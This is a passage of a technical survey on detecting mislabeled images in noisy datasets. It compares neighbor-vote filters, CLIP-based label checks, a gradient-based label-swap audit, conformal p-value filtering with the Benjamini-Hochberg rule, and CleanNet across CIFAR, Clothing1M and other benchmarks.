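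The scores of 0.98 and 0.93 are upper limits because they depend on having the true labels, which would make a filter unnecessary. Among the other networks, CLIP does best on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it beats the network trained without labels even though fewer of its neighborhoods are pure, so purity only roughly predicts how well a network will do.

Features from a network trained on the other CIFAR dataset can lower F1 to about 0.60. Flagging every label would give an F1 of 0.57 on CIFAR-100, where the noise rate is 40%, and 0.28 on CIFAR-10, where it is 16%. So the 0.61 on CIFAR-100 is close to useless, while the 0.60 on CIFAR-10 still reflects real detection. The network that learned CIFAR-10 without labels transfers better to CIFAR-100 than the one that learned it with labels (0.68 against 0.61), presumably because a network that only has to separate ten classes can discard details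 that matter for CIFAR-100, such as the difference between an oak and a maple.

### The same features for every detector

Zhu and colleagues first compared SimiFeat, using features learned without labels, with detectors that each trained a ResNet-34 on the noisy labels. Any difference in results could have come from either the filter or the features. To separate the two, they repeated the comparison with the same frozen CLIP network for every method, so the trained detectors fitted only a linear layer to the noisy labels.

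The detector CORES removes suspicious examples during training and adds a term to the loss to discourage memorization. Another detector, TracIn, scores each example by its self-influence, which is how much a training step on the example would change the loss on that same example. Mislabeled examples tend to have high self-influence. The table shows F1 on the crowdsourced labels.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, first test | CIFAR-10, CLIP | CIFAR-100, first test | CIFAR-100, CLIP |
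|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORES | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Confident learning | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| TracIn | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Deep k-NN | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| SimiFeat, vote | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| SimiFeat, ranking | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

With CLIP features, SimiFeat's lead over the best trained detector shrinks from 0.18 to 0.04 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, SimiFeat loses its lead and trails TracIn by 0.001. Most of the original lead therefore came from the features.

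A trained detector scored highest in four of the eight combinations of dataset and noise, including those with artificial noise. CORES scored highest under 60% symmetric noise on both datasets, by small margins, and under instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, by 0.86 to 0.80. But under asymmetric noise it scored only 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on CIFAR-100. SimiFeat is more dependable because the better of its two versions was never more than 0.06 behind the highest score.

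### What memorization does to features

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (November 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues measured how features change as a network fits wrong labels. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on noisy labels for 40 epochs and saved copies during training.

One of their measures is the feature margin, the similarity between an image's features and the average features of its given class, minus the highest similarity to the average of any other class. If the margin is negative, another class fits better, so the share of negative margins serves as an estimate of the noise rate. The table compares this estimate with the true rate for a small vision transformer, ViT-S, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. All figures are percentages.

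| | Majority of three workers | One worker | 20% symmetric | "Worst" human labels | 60% symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels actually wrong | 8.3 | 16.5 | 20.3 | 39.4 | 58.4 |
| Feature margin, epoch 2 | 9.1 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 59.7 |
| Feature margin, epoch 40 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Neighbor vote, epoch 40 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 25.0 |

After two epochs, the feature margin estimates the noise rate almost exactly. After 40, the network predicts nearly all of the wrong labels it was trained on, and the estimate collapses. For a cat labeled "dog", the second-closest class is usually not "cat". Among mislabeled images, the closest class other than the given one was the true class at most 8% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among CIFAR-10's nine other classes.

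The features still hold some information about which labels are wrong, because mislabeled images that the network has memorized tend to fit their assigned class less well than images that belong there. On the "worst" labels, the feature margin at epoch 40 has an AUC of 0.84. A filter could use that ranking if it had trusted labels to set its threshold, but a filter that flags only negative margins finds at most 7% of the wrong labels.

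Taking features early in training avoids most of the damage, but they can be taken too early. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the feature margin flagged 9% of images after two epochs, mostly because the network had not yet learned all the classes. Two epochs are probably enough on CIFAR-10 only because the network starts from ImageNet weights.

### A signal that survives memorization

Someone who receives a finished model may have no early copy of it. For this case Li and colleagues propose the label-swap audit, which uses gradients instead of features. An example's gradient has one number per weight, which gives the effect of that weight on the example's loss. The procedure is:

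1. Compute the gradient of each image's loss under its given label, for selected weights in the last four blocks of the network.
2. Take absolute values and divide by their sum. The result, called the gradient allocation, describes how the gradient is spread over the weights but not how large it is.
3. Average the allocations of all images with the same given label.
4. Compute a margin as before, with allocations in place of features.
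5. Find the closest other class, recompute the allocation as if the image had that label, and compute the new margin. Flag the image if the new margin is higher.

The division in step 2 matters because fitting a label shrinks its gradient. If $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to label $y$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \ell = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the score of $y$ minus a weighted average of the other classes' scores, with the weights held fixed. Suppose there are three weights and $\nabla\varphi$ is (6, −3, 1). At a probability of 1%, the gradient is (−5.94, 2.97, −0.99). At 99% it is (−0.06, 0.03, −0.01), so a score based on its size would now treat the label as correct. The allocation is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) both times.

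The formula shows only that the factor $1-p_y$ cancels. Training also changes $\nabla\varphi$, and the proof does not guarantee that it stays informative. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a layer's gradient combines the layer's inputs, which depend on the image, with an error signal, which depends on the label. A cat labeled "dog" has the inputs of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so its allocation matches neither class. Relabeling it "cat" makes both parts match the other cats.

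The experiments support this. On the "worst" human labels, the audit has an AUC of 0.965, which drops to 0.784 without the division and to 0.765 if the gradient keeps its signs. The table shows the AUC of several scores after 40 epochs for ViT-S on human labels, and their mean AUC over 22 combinations of network, dataset and noise.

| Score | CIFAR-10, "worst" | CIFAR-100, human | Mean of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
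| Label-swap audit | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| Feature margin | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.888 |
| Loss | 0.757 | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.748 | 0.799 | 0.830 |
| Self-influence | 0.747 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Neighbor vote | 0.758 | 0.685 | 0.733 |
| TracIn, with five saved copies | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.935 |

The audit had the highest AUC in all 22 cases among scores that use only the final model. TracIn, which also needs copies of the model saved during training, did about as well on average. Confident learning had a slightly higher mean on the 11 ViT-S cases (0.969 against 0.958), but it requires training four more networks. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to a similar class, the audit's AUC was much higher (0.935 against 0.691).

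On the human labels of CIFAR-100, the audit flagged 45% of the errors, and 96% of its flags were correct. It found 54% of the errors that confused broad groups of classes but only 28% of those within a group, such as one kind of tree mistaken for another. It was also much weaker on language models, with a mean AUC of 0.72.

Li and colleagues did not compare the audit with SimiFeat, so it is unclear whether the audit beats a neighbor vote on CLIP features. If a copy of the network from early in training is available, it is easier to audit. After two epochs, the loss alone identifies mislabeled images with an AUC of 0.980 on the "worst" labels.

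### Useful features from noisy training

An earlier finding seems to contradict this. In *Noisy Labels Can Induce Good Representations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on noisy labels, then replaced the final layers with a linear classifier fitted on a small trusted set. Accuracy on new images often rose sharply, so the features must have separated the true classes even where the network's own predictions were poor.

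One experiment changed 80% of each CIFAR-100 class's labels to the next class on the list. DivideMix, a noise-robust training method, reached an accuracy of only 0.2%, because it had learned to give most images the next class's name. Fitting a new linear layer to ten trusted images per class raised accuracy to 73.8%, because the features were good and only the names were wrong. Under 80% symmetric noise, which doesn't rename classes consistently, the same procedure gave no improvement.

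The benefit also depends on the design of the network. Convolutional networks, which suit images, gained much more than plain fully connected ones.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different images. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on new images, whereas a filter needs good features for the mislabeled training images. A network can group new cat images with other cats and still group a memorized cat, mislabeled as a dog, with the dogs. Both groups also find that the last layers degrade most. When the label-swap audit used only the network's final layer, its mean AUC on the ViT-S cases fell from 0.957 after two epochs to 0.654 after 40, while the version that uses four blocks still had a mean AUC of 0.958.

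Earlier layers can supply better features even when the network never trains on the labels. Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, used SimCLR to train a network on web-search images, many of which showed none of the intended classes. Features from earlier layers separated right from wrong labels better than features from the last layer.

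But filtering with label-free features can discard useful images. Albert and colleagues used such features to refine the flags of PLS, a noise-robust method, and got a better AUC. Yet a classifier trained on the images that the refined filter kept was less accurate than one trained on the images that PLS kept (58.6% versus 59.5% at 20% noise, and 41.3% versus 45.1% at 80%). The correctly labeled images that the refined filter lost were few but valuable for learning the class. Most showed the object on a plain black or white background, and SimCLR had apparently grouped them by background rather than by object.

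### Class names in place of trusted labels

CLIP can check a label without using any other label in the dataset. It converts a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into a vector that can be compared with an image's features. Zero-shot classification computes the image's similarity to one such phrase per class, then applies the softmax to get class probabilities. If most curled-up cats are labeled "dog", a neighbor vote fails, but CLIP's comparison with the word "cat" is unaffected.

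The simplest filter keeps an image only if its label matches CLIP's top prediction, so it discards every correctly labeled image that CLIP misclassifies. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors*, tested this filter on CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise. Of the labels it kept, 99.8% were correct, but it kept only 64% of the correct labels. On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, it kept 53% of the correct labels.

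*CLIPCleaner* (Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2024) improves the descriptions by adding typical features of each class, such as an animal's color or habitat, from lists generated by ChatGPT. An image then has to pass two tests. The first compares the probability of the given label with the probability of the label CLIP ranks highest. The second divides the images of each class into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and only the low-loss images pass.

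This makes CLIPCleaner very selective. On CIFAR-10 with 10% instance-dependent noise, 99.7% of the labels it keeps are right, but it rejects 29% of the right labels. If every rejected label counts as flagged, recall is about 98% and precision is only about 27%. At 40% noise, precision rises to about 76%, mainly because there are more wrong labels to find. A second training stage brings back some of the rejected images.

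Feng and colleagues also compared zero-shot classification with a classifier trained on CLIP's image features and the noisy labels. Their theoretical bounds suggest that zero-shot classification does worse when the images differ from CLIP's training data or the phrases naming the classes are poor, while the trained classifier does worse when the labels are noisier. In their experiments, zero-shot classification gradually overtook the trained classifier as the noise rate rose.

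DeFT, a method by Wei, Li and colleagues, learns its phrases from the noisy data. Each class has a positive and a negative phrase, both made of learned vectors followed by the class name. DeFT accepts a label if the image is closer to the positive phrase than to the negative one, which gives each image its own threshold and doesn't require knowing the noise rate. To learn the negative phrases, DeFT pairs images with randomly chosen labels, which are almost always wrong when there are many classes. It also adapts CLIP's image network by training a few added parameters, because retraining all the weights on noisy labels distorts the features.

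On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, DeFT kept 98% of the correct labels, and 99.5% of the labels it kept were correct. On CUB-200 with 60% noise, the figures were 96% and 94%. For datasets with real labeling errors, Wei, Li and colleagues also required the model's own prediction to match the label, because those errors were more complex.

LEMoN combines class names with neighbors. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, add up three distances:

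$$s = d + \beta s_n + \gamma s_m.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the image and the text of its label. The term $s_n$ measures how much the label differs from those of the nearest images, and $s_m$ measures how far the image is from images with similar labels. Neighbors count for less if they are far away or if their own labels look wrong. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms, and they can be fixed in advance or tuned on examples whose labels are known to be right or wrong.

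The next table gives the AUC on datasets with real label errors. The first two detectors train a classifier on the noisy data and track its outputs throughout training. The others don't need this training. Stanford Cars is a set of car photographs labeled by model and year.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the margin | 0.983 | 0.923 | 0.831 | 0.704 |
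| Dataset cartography | 0.982 | 0.918 | 0.851 | 0.722 |
| CLIP similarity ($d$ alone) | 0.922 | 0.808 | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Deep k-NN, no classifier | 0.978 | 0.874 | 0.832 | 0.715 |
| LEMoN, fixed settings | 0.977 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.726 |
| LEMoN, tuned settings | 0.981 | 0.908 | 0.900 | 0.731 |

The trained detectors do slightly better on both CIFAR datasets. The detectors that use class names do clearly better on Mini-ImageNet, where the label errors come from web searches. None of the detectors does well on Stanford Cars.

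### Is a pretrained network an unfair advantage?

CLIP and networks trained on ImageNet have learned from far more images than the noisy dataset contains. Many noise-robust methods train a small network from scratch, so comparing them with filtering that uses CLIP or ImageNet features mostly measures the value of the extra data.

A pretrained network has a large advantage even without a filter. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, ordinary training from scratch reaches 62.0% accuracy in Feng and colleagues' comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP reaches 86.7% at the same noise rate in Wei, Li and colleagues' experiments, and DeFT raises this to 89.4%. DeFT's filtering therefore accounts for less than 3 of the 27 points between training from scratch and DeFT. The rest of the gap may not come from pretraining alone, because the networks also differ in size.

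CLIP may also be good enough to replace the classifier that the filter is meant to help. It classifies CIFAR-10 with 90% accuracy without using any training labels. On a version of Mini-ImageNet with label errors from the web, Feng and colleagues' small network reached 54% accuracy after training with CLIPCleaner, while CLIP alone reached 78%. They note that CLIP is a larger network. On their other five datasets, the small network was more accurate than CLIP.

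This is a reason not to credit the filter's design for the improvement, but it isn't a reason to avoid CLIP when cleaning a dataset, since CLIP is free to download and makes the filter better. A fair test gives every method the same pretrained network. Zhu and colleagues did this with CLIP features, and Wei, Li and colleagues did it by fine-tuning CLIP for every method they compared with DeFT.

### Fine-grained classes and specialist images

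General-purpose features work less well when the classes differ only in small details. On Clothing1M, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is about 40%, while about 62% of the labels are right. CLIP's top prediction is therefore less reliable than the labels it is supposed to check. Feng and colleagues suspect that deleting examples may be the wrong strategy for such data, because the right class is often too uncertain for a yes-or-no decision.

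Briefly training the feature network on the noisy dataset can help. Zhu and colleagues could not compute F1 on Clothing1M, so they judged their filter by the accuracy of a network trained on the images it kept. ImageNet features gave 72.4% and CLIP features 72.5%. Training the ImageNet network on the noisy labels for one epoch before extracting features raised the accuracy to 73.6%.

On Stanford Cars with 20% symmetric noise, DeFT's adaptation kept 99.6% of the correct labels, and 98.7% of the labels it kept were correct. But under symmetric noise, the wrong label usually names a car that looks quite different. LEMoN's AUC of 0.73 on car photographs with label errors from the web is probably closer to what a user would get.

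Specialist images raise a different problem, because general image collections contain few of them. Zhang and colleagues tested LEMoN on chest X-rays paired with radiology reports, after swapping 40% of the reports among patients with the same disease label. With features from BiomedCLIP, which was trained on a broad collection of biomedical images and text, LEMoN detected the swapped reports with an AUC of 0.70. With a CLIP network trained from scratch on the noisy X-ray data, the AUC was 0.77. Training on X-rays with noisy reports therefore worked better than training on other kinds of images with clean captions, at least with about 369,000 X-rays to learn from. CheXzero, a network trained on the same X-rays with the correct reports, reached 0.89.

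A stronger general network doesn't necessarily solve this. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are recent networks trained on large image collections without labels. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares them as starting points for classifiers of chest X-rays. DINOv3 did best with clean labels, reaching an AUC of 0.903 for recognizing disease. At 40% label noise it kept only 86% of that figure and ranked last, behind DINOv2 (90%) and an ordinary ImageNet network (94%). But training these classifiers on the noisy labels also changed the networks' features. A filter that leaves DINOv3 frozen would avoid this, so the ranking might not carry over.

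## How can a clean validation set decide which labels to remove?

A score ranks labels by how suspicious they are, but a filter also needs a cutoff. SimiFeat derives its cutoff from an estimate of the noise rate, and Fang and colleagues' filter divides the scores into two groups even when nearly all labels are right. A clean validation set provides a cutoff more directly. Its labels are known to be right, so a training label that scores below almost all of them is probably wrong.

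*Delving into Noisy Label Detection with Clean Data* (Yu, Ma and Liu, 2023) introduces BHN, a filter based on this idea. The user sets a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged labels that are correct, and BHN computes the cutoff.

### From scores to p-values

BHN has five steps:

1. Split the clean images into two halves.
2. Train a network, the scorer, on the first half. It never trains on the noisy labels, so it cannot memorize them.
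3. Score every image in the second half, the calibration set, and every noisy image. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the scorer gives to the image's label.
4. Turn each noisy image's score into a p-value by comparing it with the calibration scores.
5. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to the p-values and delete the images it flags.

With $m$ calibration images, the p-value of a noisy image with score $s$ is

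$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration images that score } s \text{ or lower}\}}{m+1}.$$

If a cat labeled "dog" scores lower than all of 99 calibration images, its p-value is 1/100.

If an image's label is correct, the image and the $m$ calibration images are $m+1$ draws from the same source. Its score is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The formula adds one to the numerator and denominator to keep this guarantee. Without the added ones, and with six calibration images, a correct label would get a p-value of 0.25 or less 29% of the time.

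A fixed cutoff on the p-values works badly when errors are rare. Suppose 300 of 30,000 noisy images have wrong labels. Flagging every p-value up to 0.05 would catch about 1,485 right labels and at most 300 wrong ones, so at least 83% of the flags would be mistakes. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule, from 1995, adapts the cutoff to the data. It sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

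$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{N}\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate. It then flags the $k$ images with the smallest p-values. The reasoning is that at most about $Nt$ right labels have p-values of $t$ or less. If the rule flags $k$ images at that cutoff, the share of mistakes is at most about $Nt/k$, and the rule keeps this figure at or below $\alpha$.

For example, with 99 calibration images, ten noisy images and a target of 10%, the limit for the $k$-th smallest p-value is $k$ × 0.01.

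| Noisy image | Calibration images scoring as low or lower | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 41 | 0.42 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 68 | 0.69 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 90 | 0.91 | 0.10 | no |

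The fifth image is the last one within its limit, so BHN flags the first five, including the third, whose p-value is above its own limit. If all ten labels were right, an average of 0.5 images would have a p-value of 0.05 or less, which is 10% of the five flagged.

### What the guarantee covers

If $\pi_0$ is the share of right labels in the noisy set, BHN's false discovery rate is at most

$$\pi_0\,\alpha \le \alpha.$$

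With a 10% target and 60% of the labels wrong, the actual limit is 4%. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, studied the same procedure for uses such as finding faint galaxies. They proved that the false discovery rate equals $\pi_0\alpha$ exactly when $\alpha(m+1)/N$ is a whole number, as it is in the example above.

The proof assumes that scores have no ties and that the correctly labeled noisy images are independent of each other and of the clean data. The p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain many low-scoring images, every p-value goes up. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this dependence is positive, and Yu and colleagues prove the same for BHN. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule stays valid under positive dependence, as the textbook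 *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Without this result, one would need the version of the rule that tolerates any dependence, which divides the target by about 11 for 30,000 images.

The correctly labeled images in the noisy set also have to resemble the calibration images, and this condition is easier to break. It requires the noise to leave the same share of labels correct on every kind of image, although Yu and colleagues describe BHN as free of assumptions about the noise. Suppose the clean and noisy sets are each half cats and half trucks, and trucks are easier to score. At some cutoff, BHN flags 4% of the cats in the clean set and none of the trucks, or 2% of the set. If 80% of the trucks in the noisy set have wrong labels and all the cats have correct ones, five in six of the correct labels are on cats. BHN then flags 3.3% of the correct labels instead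 of 2%, which is two thirds more than its p-values imply.

People more often mislabel hard images, so the correctly labeled images left in the noisy set are easier than those in the clean set. BHN would then make fewer mistakes than its limit allows and probably miss more wrong labels. Either problem goes away if someone checks a random sample of the noisy set by hand and uses the images whose labels are right for calibration.

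BHN's experiments did not test this condition. Their "instance-dependent" noise gives each image a random chance of being mislabeled, and the image's content affects only which wrong class it gets. Hard images are therefore as likely as easy ones to keep their correct labels. The one experiment with real labeling errors, on Clothing1M, measured only the final classifier's accuracy.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. Bates and colleagues show how much the result can vary from set to set. With 100 calibration images, a p-value cutoff of 0.1 should flag 10% of correct labels, but it has a real chance of flagging more than 15%. With 1,600 images, it is very unlikely to flag more than 12%. At a cutoff of 0.01, however, even 1,600 images can easily result in flagging 1.5% of correct labels instead of 1%, and the rule uses small cutoffs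 when errors are rare.

They also propose stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. These p-values are larger, so the filter flags fewer images. With 1,000 calibration images, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

When many labels are wrong, $\pi_0\alpha$ is well below the target, so the filter could flag more images and still meet the target. Storey's correction estimates $\pi_0$ from the number of large p-values and divides the target by that estimate. In the example, two of the ten p-values exceed 0.5, which gives an estimate of (1 + 2)/(10 × 0.5) = 0.6. The target rises to 0.1/0.6, or 16.7%, and the rule flags the sixth image too. Bates and colleagues also proved that the false discovery rate stays below the original 10% even then. BHN doesn't use this correction, and might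 find more errors if it did.

The guarantee also says nothing about recall. A scorer that gives random scores would meet it by flagging almost nothing.

### If the clean set isn't clean

A few wrong labels in the calibration set can stop BHN from working. Suppose 1,500 of 30,000 noisy images have wrong labels, the target is 10%, and the scorer gives every wrong label a lower score than every right one. With 1,000 clean calibration images, each wrong label gets a p-value of about 0.001. The limit for 1,500 flags is 0.005, so BHN flags all the wrong labels.

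Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 calibration labels are wrong. These ten score as low as the errors BHN is looking for, so the p-values of the 1,500 wrong labels are spread between 0.001 and 0.011. The limit rises only from almost zero to 0.005 across those images, so every p-value is above its limit and BHN flags nothing. With a perfect scorer and a large calibration set, the share of wrong calibration labels has to stay below the noise rate times the target, here 0.5%. CIFAR-10's original test labels have an estimated error rate of 0.54%, so a set that most people would call clean may not be clean enough to find rare errors.

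Yu and Wei (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, found that when calibration labels are noisy, related selection methods either exceed their false discovery limit or miss many of the examples they should select. Their method treats the classes separately and accounts for the noise when estimating the number of false selections. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

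### How many calibration images are enough?

The smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, and BHN can flag nothing if even this is above the limit. Suppose the scorer can detect $k$ wrong labels among $N$ noisy images. The limit for the last of them is $\alpha k/N$, so

$$\frac{1}{m+1} \le \frac{\alpha k}{N}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m \ge \frac{N}{\alpha k} - 1.$$

Suppose there are 30,000 noisy images, the noise rate is 60% and the target is 10%. A perfect scorer detects 18,000 errors, and 16 calibration images could be enough. At a 1% noise rate there are only 300 errors, and 999 calibration images are needed. Only the ratio $k/N$ matters, so a noisy set of three million images would need no more calibration images at the same ratio. The next table gives the minimum for a 10% target.

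| Noise rate | All errors detectable | Half of them detectable |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 33 |
| 10% | 99 | 199 |
| 5% | 199 | 399 |
| 1% | 999 | 1,999 |

Mary and Roquain reached the same rule, $m \approx N/(\alpha k)$, by asking when the procedure finds about as many errors as it would if it knew the exact distribution of scores for correct labels. In their simulations, as few as 5 or 10 calibration examples were enough when errors were very common. But finding a single error among 30,000 images would take about 300,000 calibration images. They proved that in such cases any procedure using the same scores needs a calibration set roughly as large as the noisy set.

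These minimums are enough only if no calibration image scores unusually low. With 16 calibration images, the smallest p-value is 1/17, which is within the limit only if BHN flags at least 17,648 of the 30,000 images. The next p-value, 2/17, always exceeds the limit. BHN therefore flags either every image that scores below all 16 calibration images or nothing. One correctly labeled hairless cat among the 16 could lower the cutoff so far that too few errors fall below it for BHN to flag any. Bates and colleagues' stricter p-values would require about 4,600 calibration images at 1% noise instead of 999.

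None of these figures include the clean images that train the scorer, and those turn out to be the larger expense.

### BHN's results

Yu and colleagues set a target of 10% and compared BHN with CORES, confident learning and both versions of SimiFeat. They deleted the flagged images and trained a ResNet-34 on the rest. In each row of the table, a version of SimiFeat was the best competitor for F1 and for final accuracy. The limit is $\pi_0\alpha$, and all values except F1 are percentages.

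| Noise | Limit | False discovery rate | Recall | F1 | F1, SimiFeat | Final accuracy | Accuracy, SimiFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 4 | 3.8 | 95.9 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 86.3 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 30% asymmetric | 7 | 7.2 | 91.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 89.8 | 84.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% instance-dependent | 6 | 6.0 | 91.2 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 88.6 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 4 | 4.1 | 81.3 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 46.2 | 37.4 |
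| CIFAR-100, 30% asymmetric | 7 | 7.8 | 67.1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 61.5 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent | 6 | 6.5 | 73.0 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 58.1 | 50.7 |

The observed false discovery rate is always within 0.8 points of the theoretical prediction. The guarantee holds on average, so a single calibration set could produce a gap that large by chance. Recall depends on the scorer and is lower on CIFAR-100, especially under asymmetric noise.

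BHN's lead was largest at low noise rates, where many filters flag too many labels. On CIFAR-10 with 10% symmetric noise, SimiFeat's vote had an F1 of 0.51, while BHN's was 0.33 higher. Replacing the log-probability with the cosine score that SimiFeat uses made little difference, changing F1 by less than 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and by about 0.01 to 0.03 on CIFAR-100.

On Clothing1M, a ResNet-50 trained on all the training images reached 70.3% accuracy. Filtering with SimiFeat raised this to 72.4%, CORES to 73.2% and BHN to 75.5%. These figures are from the epoch with the best test accuracy, which slightly overstates the accuracy of every method.

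The comparison is unfair because BHN had a large set of clean labels and its competitors had none. In an experiment that varied the noise rate, Yu and colleagues used 60% of the CIFAR training images as the noisy set. That leaves 20,000 clean images, with 10,000 for the scorer and 10,000 for calibration. The main experiments seem to have used the same split, since SimiFeat's F1 for ResNet-18 at 60% noise is 88.34% in both. On Clothing1M, the scorer trained on 47,570 hand-labeled images and calibration used another 14,313. Yu and colleagues did not compare BHN with other methods that use clean labels, such as Gold Loss Correction, which uses them to estimate how classes get confused.

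The confident-learning baseline also looks broken. On CIFAR-10, the share of flagged images that were mislabeled matched the noise rate at all three rates tested (60, 30 and 40%), as it would if images were flagged at random. It did no better on CIFAR-100. In the benchmark of Pickler and colleagues, a simple version of confident learning found 91% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 at 20% symmetric noise while flagging only as many images as there were errors. The problem is probably how the baseline was run for the BHN comparison, so BHN's lead over it is weak evidence that BHN is better.

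### CleanNet and yes-or-no checks

CleanNet, from Lee and colleagues, doesn't need correct labels, only yes-or-no checks of whether a given label is right. It works as follows:

1. Compute features for the images with a given label, group them into 50 clusters and take the cluster centers as references for the class.
2. Combine the 50 references into a single class vector with a small network that gives more weight to some references than to others.
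3. Convert the features of the image under test into a vector of the same length with a second network.
4. Flag the label if the cosine between the two vectors is below a threshold, which the hand-checked images also help to set.

The references come from noisy labels, so a group of dog images mislabeled as cats could supply one of the references for "cat". Training on the hand-checked labels teaches the networks to discount such a reference. It pushes the cosine toward 1 for labels that a person confirmed and penalizes any cosine above 0.1 for labels that a person rejected.

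CleanNet can also evaluate labels in classes where nobody has checked any, because all classes share the same two networks. For example, what it learns about good references for pizza and sushi can apply to ramen.

Lee and colleagues measured how often each detector misjudged whether a label was correct, averaged over classes. Accepting every label gives an error rate of 19.7% on Food-101N and 38.5% on Clothing1M.

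| Detector | Hand checks | Food-101N | Clothing1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the noisy labels | only to choose a setting | 16.6% | 23.6% |
| Nearest neighbors | yes | 13.3% | 17.6% |
| Small network for each class | yes | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| CleanNet | yes | 9.6% | 15.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from the hand checks, since a plain two-layer network that uses them does almost as well as CleanNet. CleanNet's design is an advantage when some dishes have no checks. When 50 of the 101 dishes had none, its error rate on those 50 was 11.0%, compared with 10.1% for the two-layer networks, which had checks for every dish.

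Lee and colleagues got higher accuracy when they used CleanNet's scores to weight training images than when they used them to delete images. Weighting each image by its cosine score gave 84.0% accuracy on Food-101N and 74.7% on Clothing1M, compared with 83.5% and 74.2% for deletion. Ordinary training on the noisy labels gave 81.4% and 68.9%.

The CleanNet paper also tests how much checking a small share of the labels improves accuracy on WebVision, a set of 2.4 million web images in 1,000 classes. Verifying every label raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.3%. CleanNet achieved 47% of that gain with checks on 3.2% of the images, spread over 308 classes. A network trained on ImageNet, rather than people, checked the labels, so its mistakes may differ from human ones.

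### Tuning a detector on hand-checked examples

Hand-checked examples can also help choose a detector's settings. Pickler and colleagues tested this with checks on 1, 5 or 10% of the training set. They had each detector flag as many images as there were wrong labels, instead of tuning its threshold, and measured the share of wrong labels it missed.

Their best all-round detector averages the network's class probabilities over training epochs and compares the average for the given label with the highest average among the other labels. The checks determined which epochs to average. Another detector, CTRL, groups images by how their losses change during training, and the checks determined the number of groups and time windows. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels missed.

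| Dataset | Detector | No checks | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | Averaged probabilities | 23.3 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CTRL | 44.5 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | Averaged probabilities | 12.6 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, "worst" | CTRL | 38.2 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| Clothing1M | Averaged probabilities | 28.5 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 28.4 |
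| Food-101N | Averaged probabilities | 35.1 | 35.9 | 34.9 | 35.2 |

Tuning substantially improved CTRL, whose default settings were poor, but did little for the better detector. Tuning on too few checked labels can make a detector worse. In a dataset of mushroom descriptions, 1% is only about 59 examples, and tuning on them raised the share of errors missed by the averaged-probability method from 0.2% to 12.4%. Pickler and colleagues conclude that people's time is usually better spent correcting the labels that an untuned detector flags.

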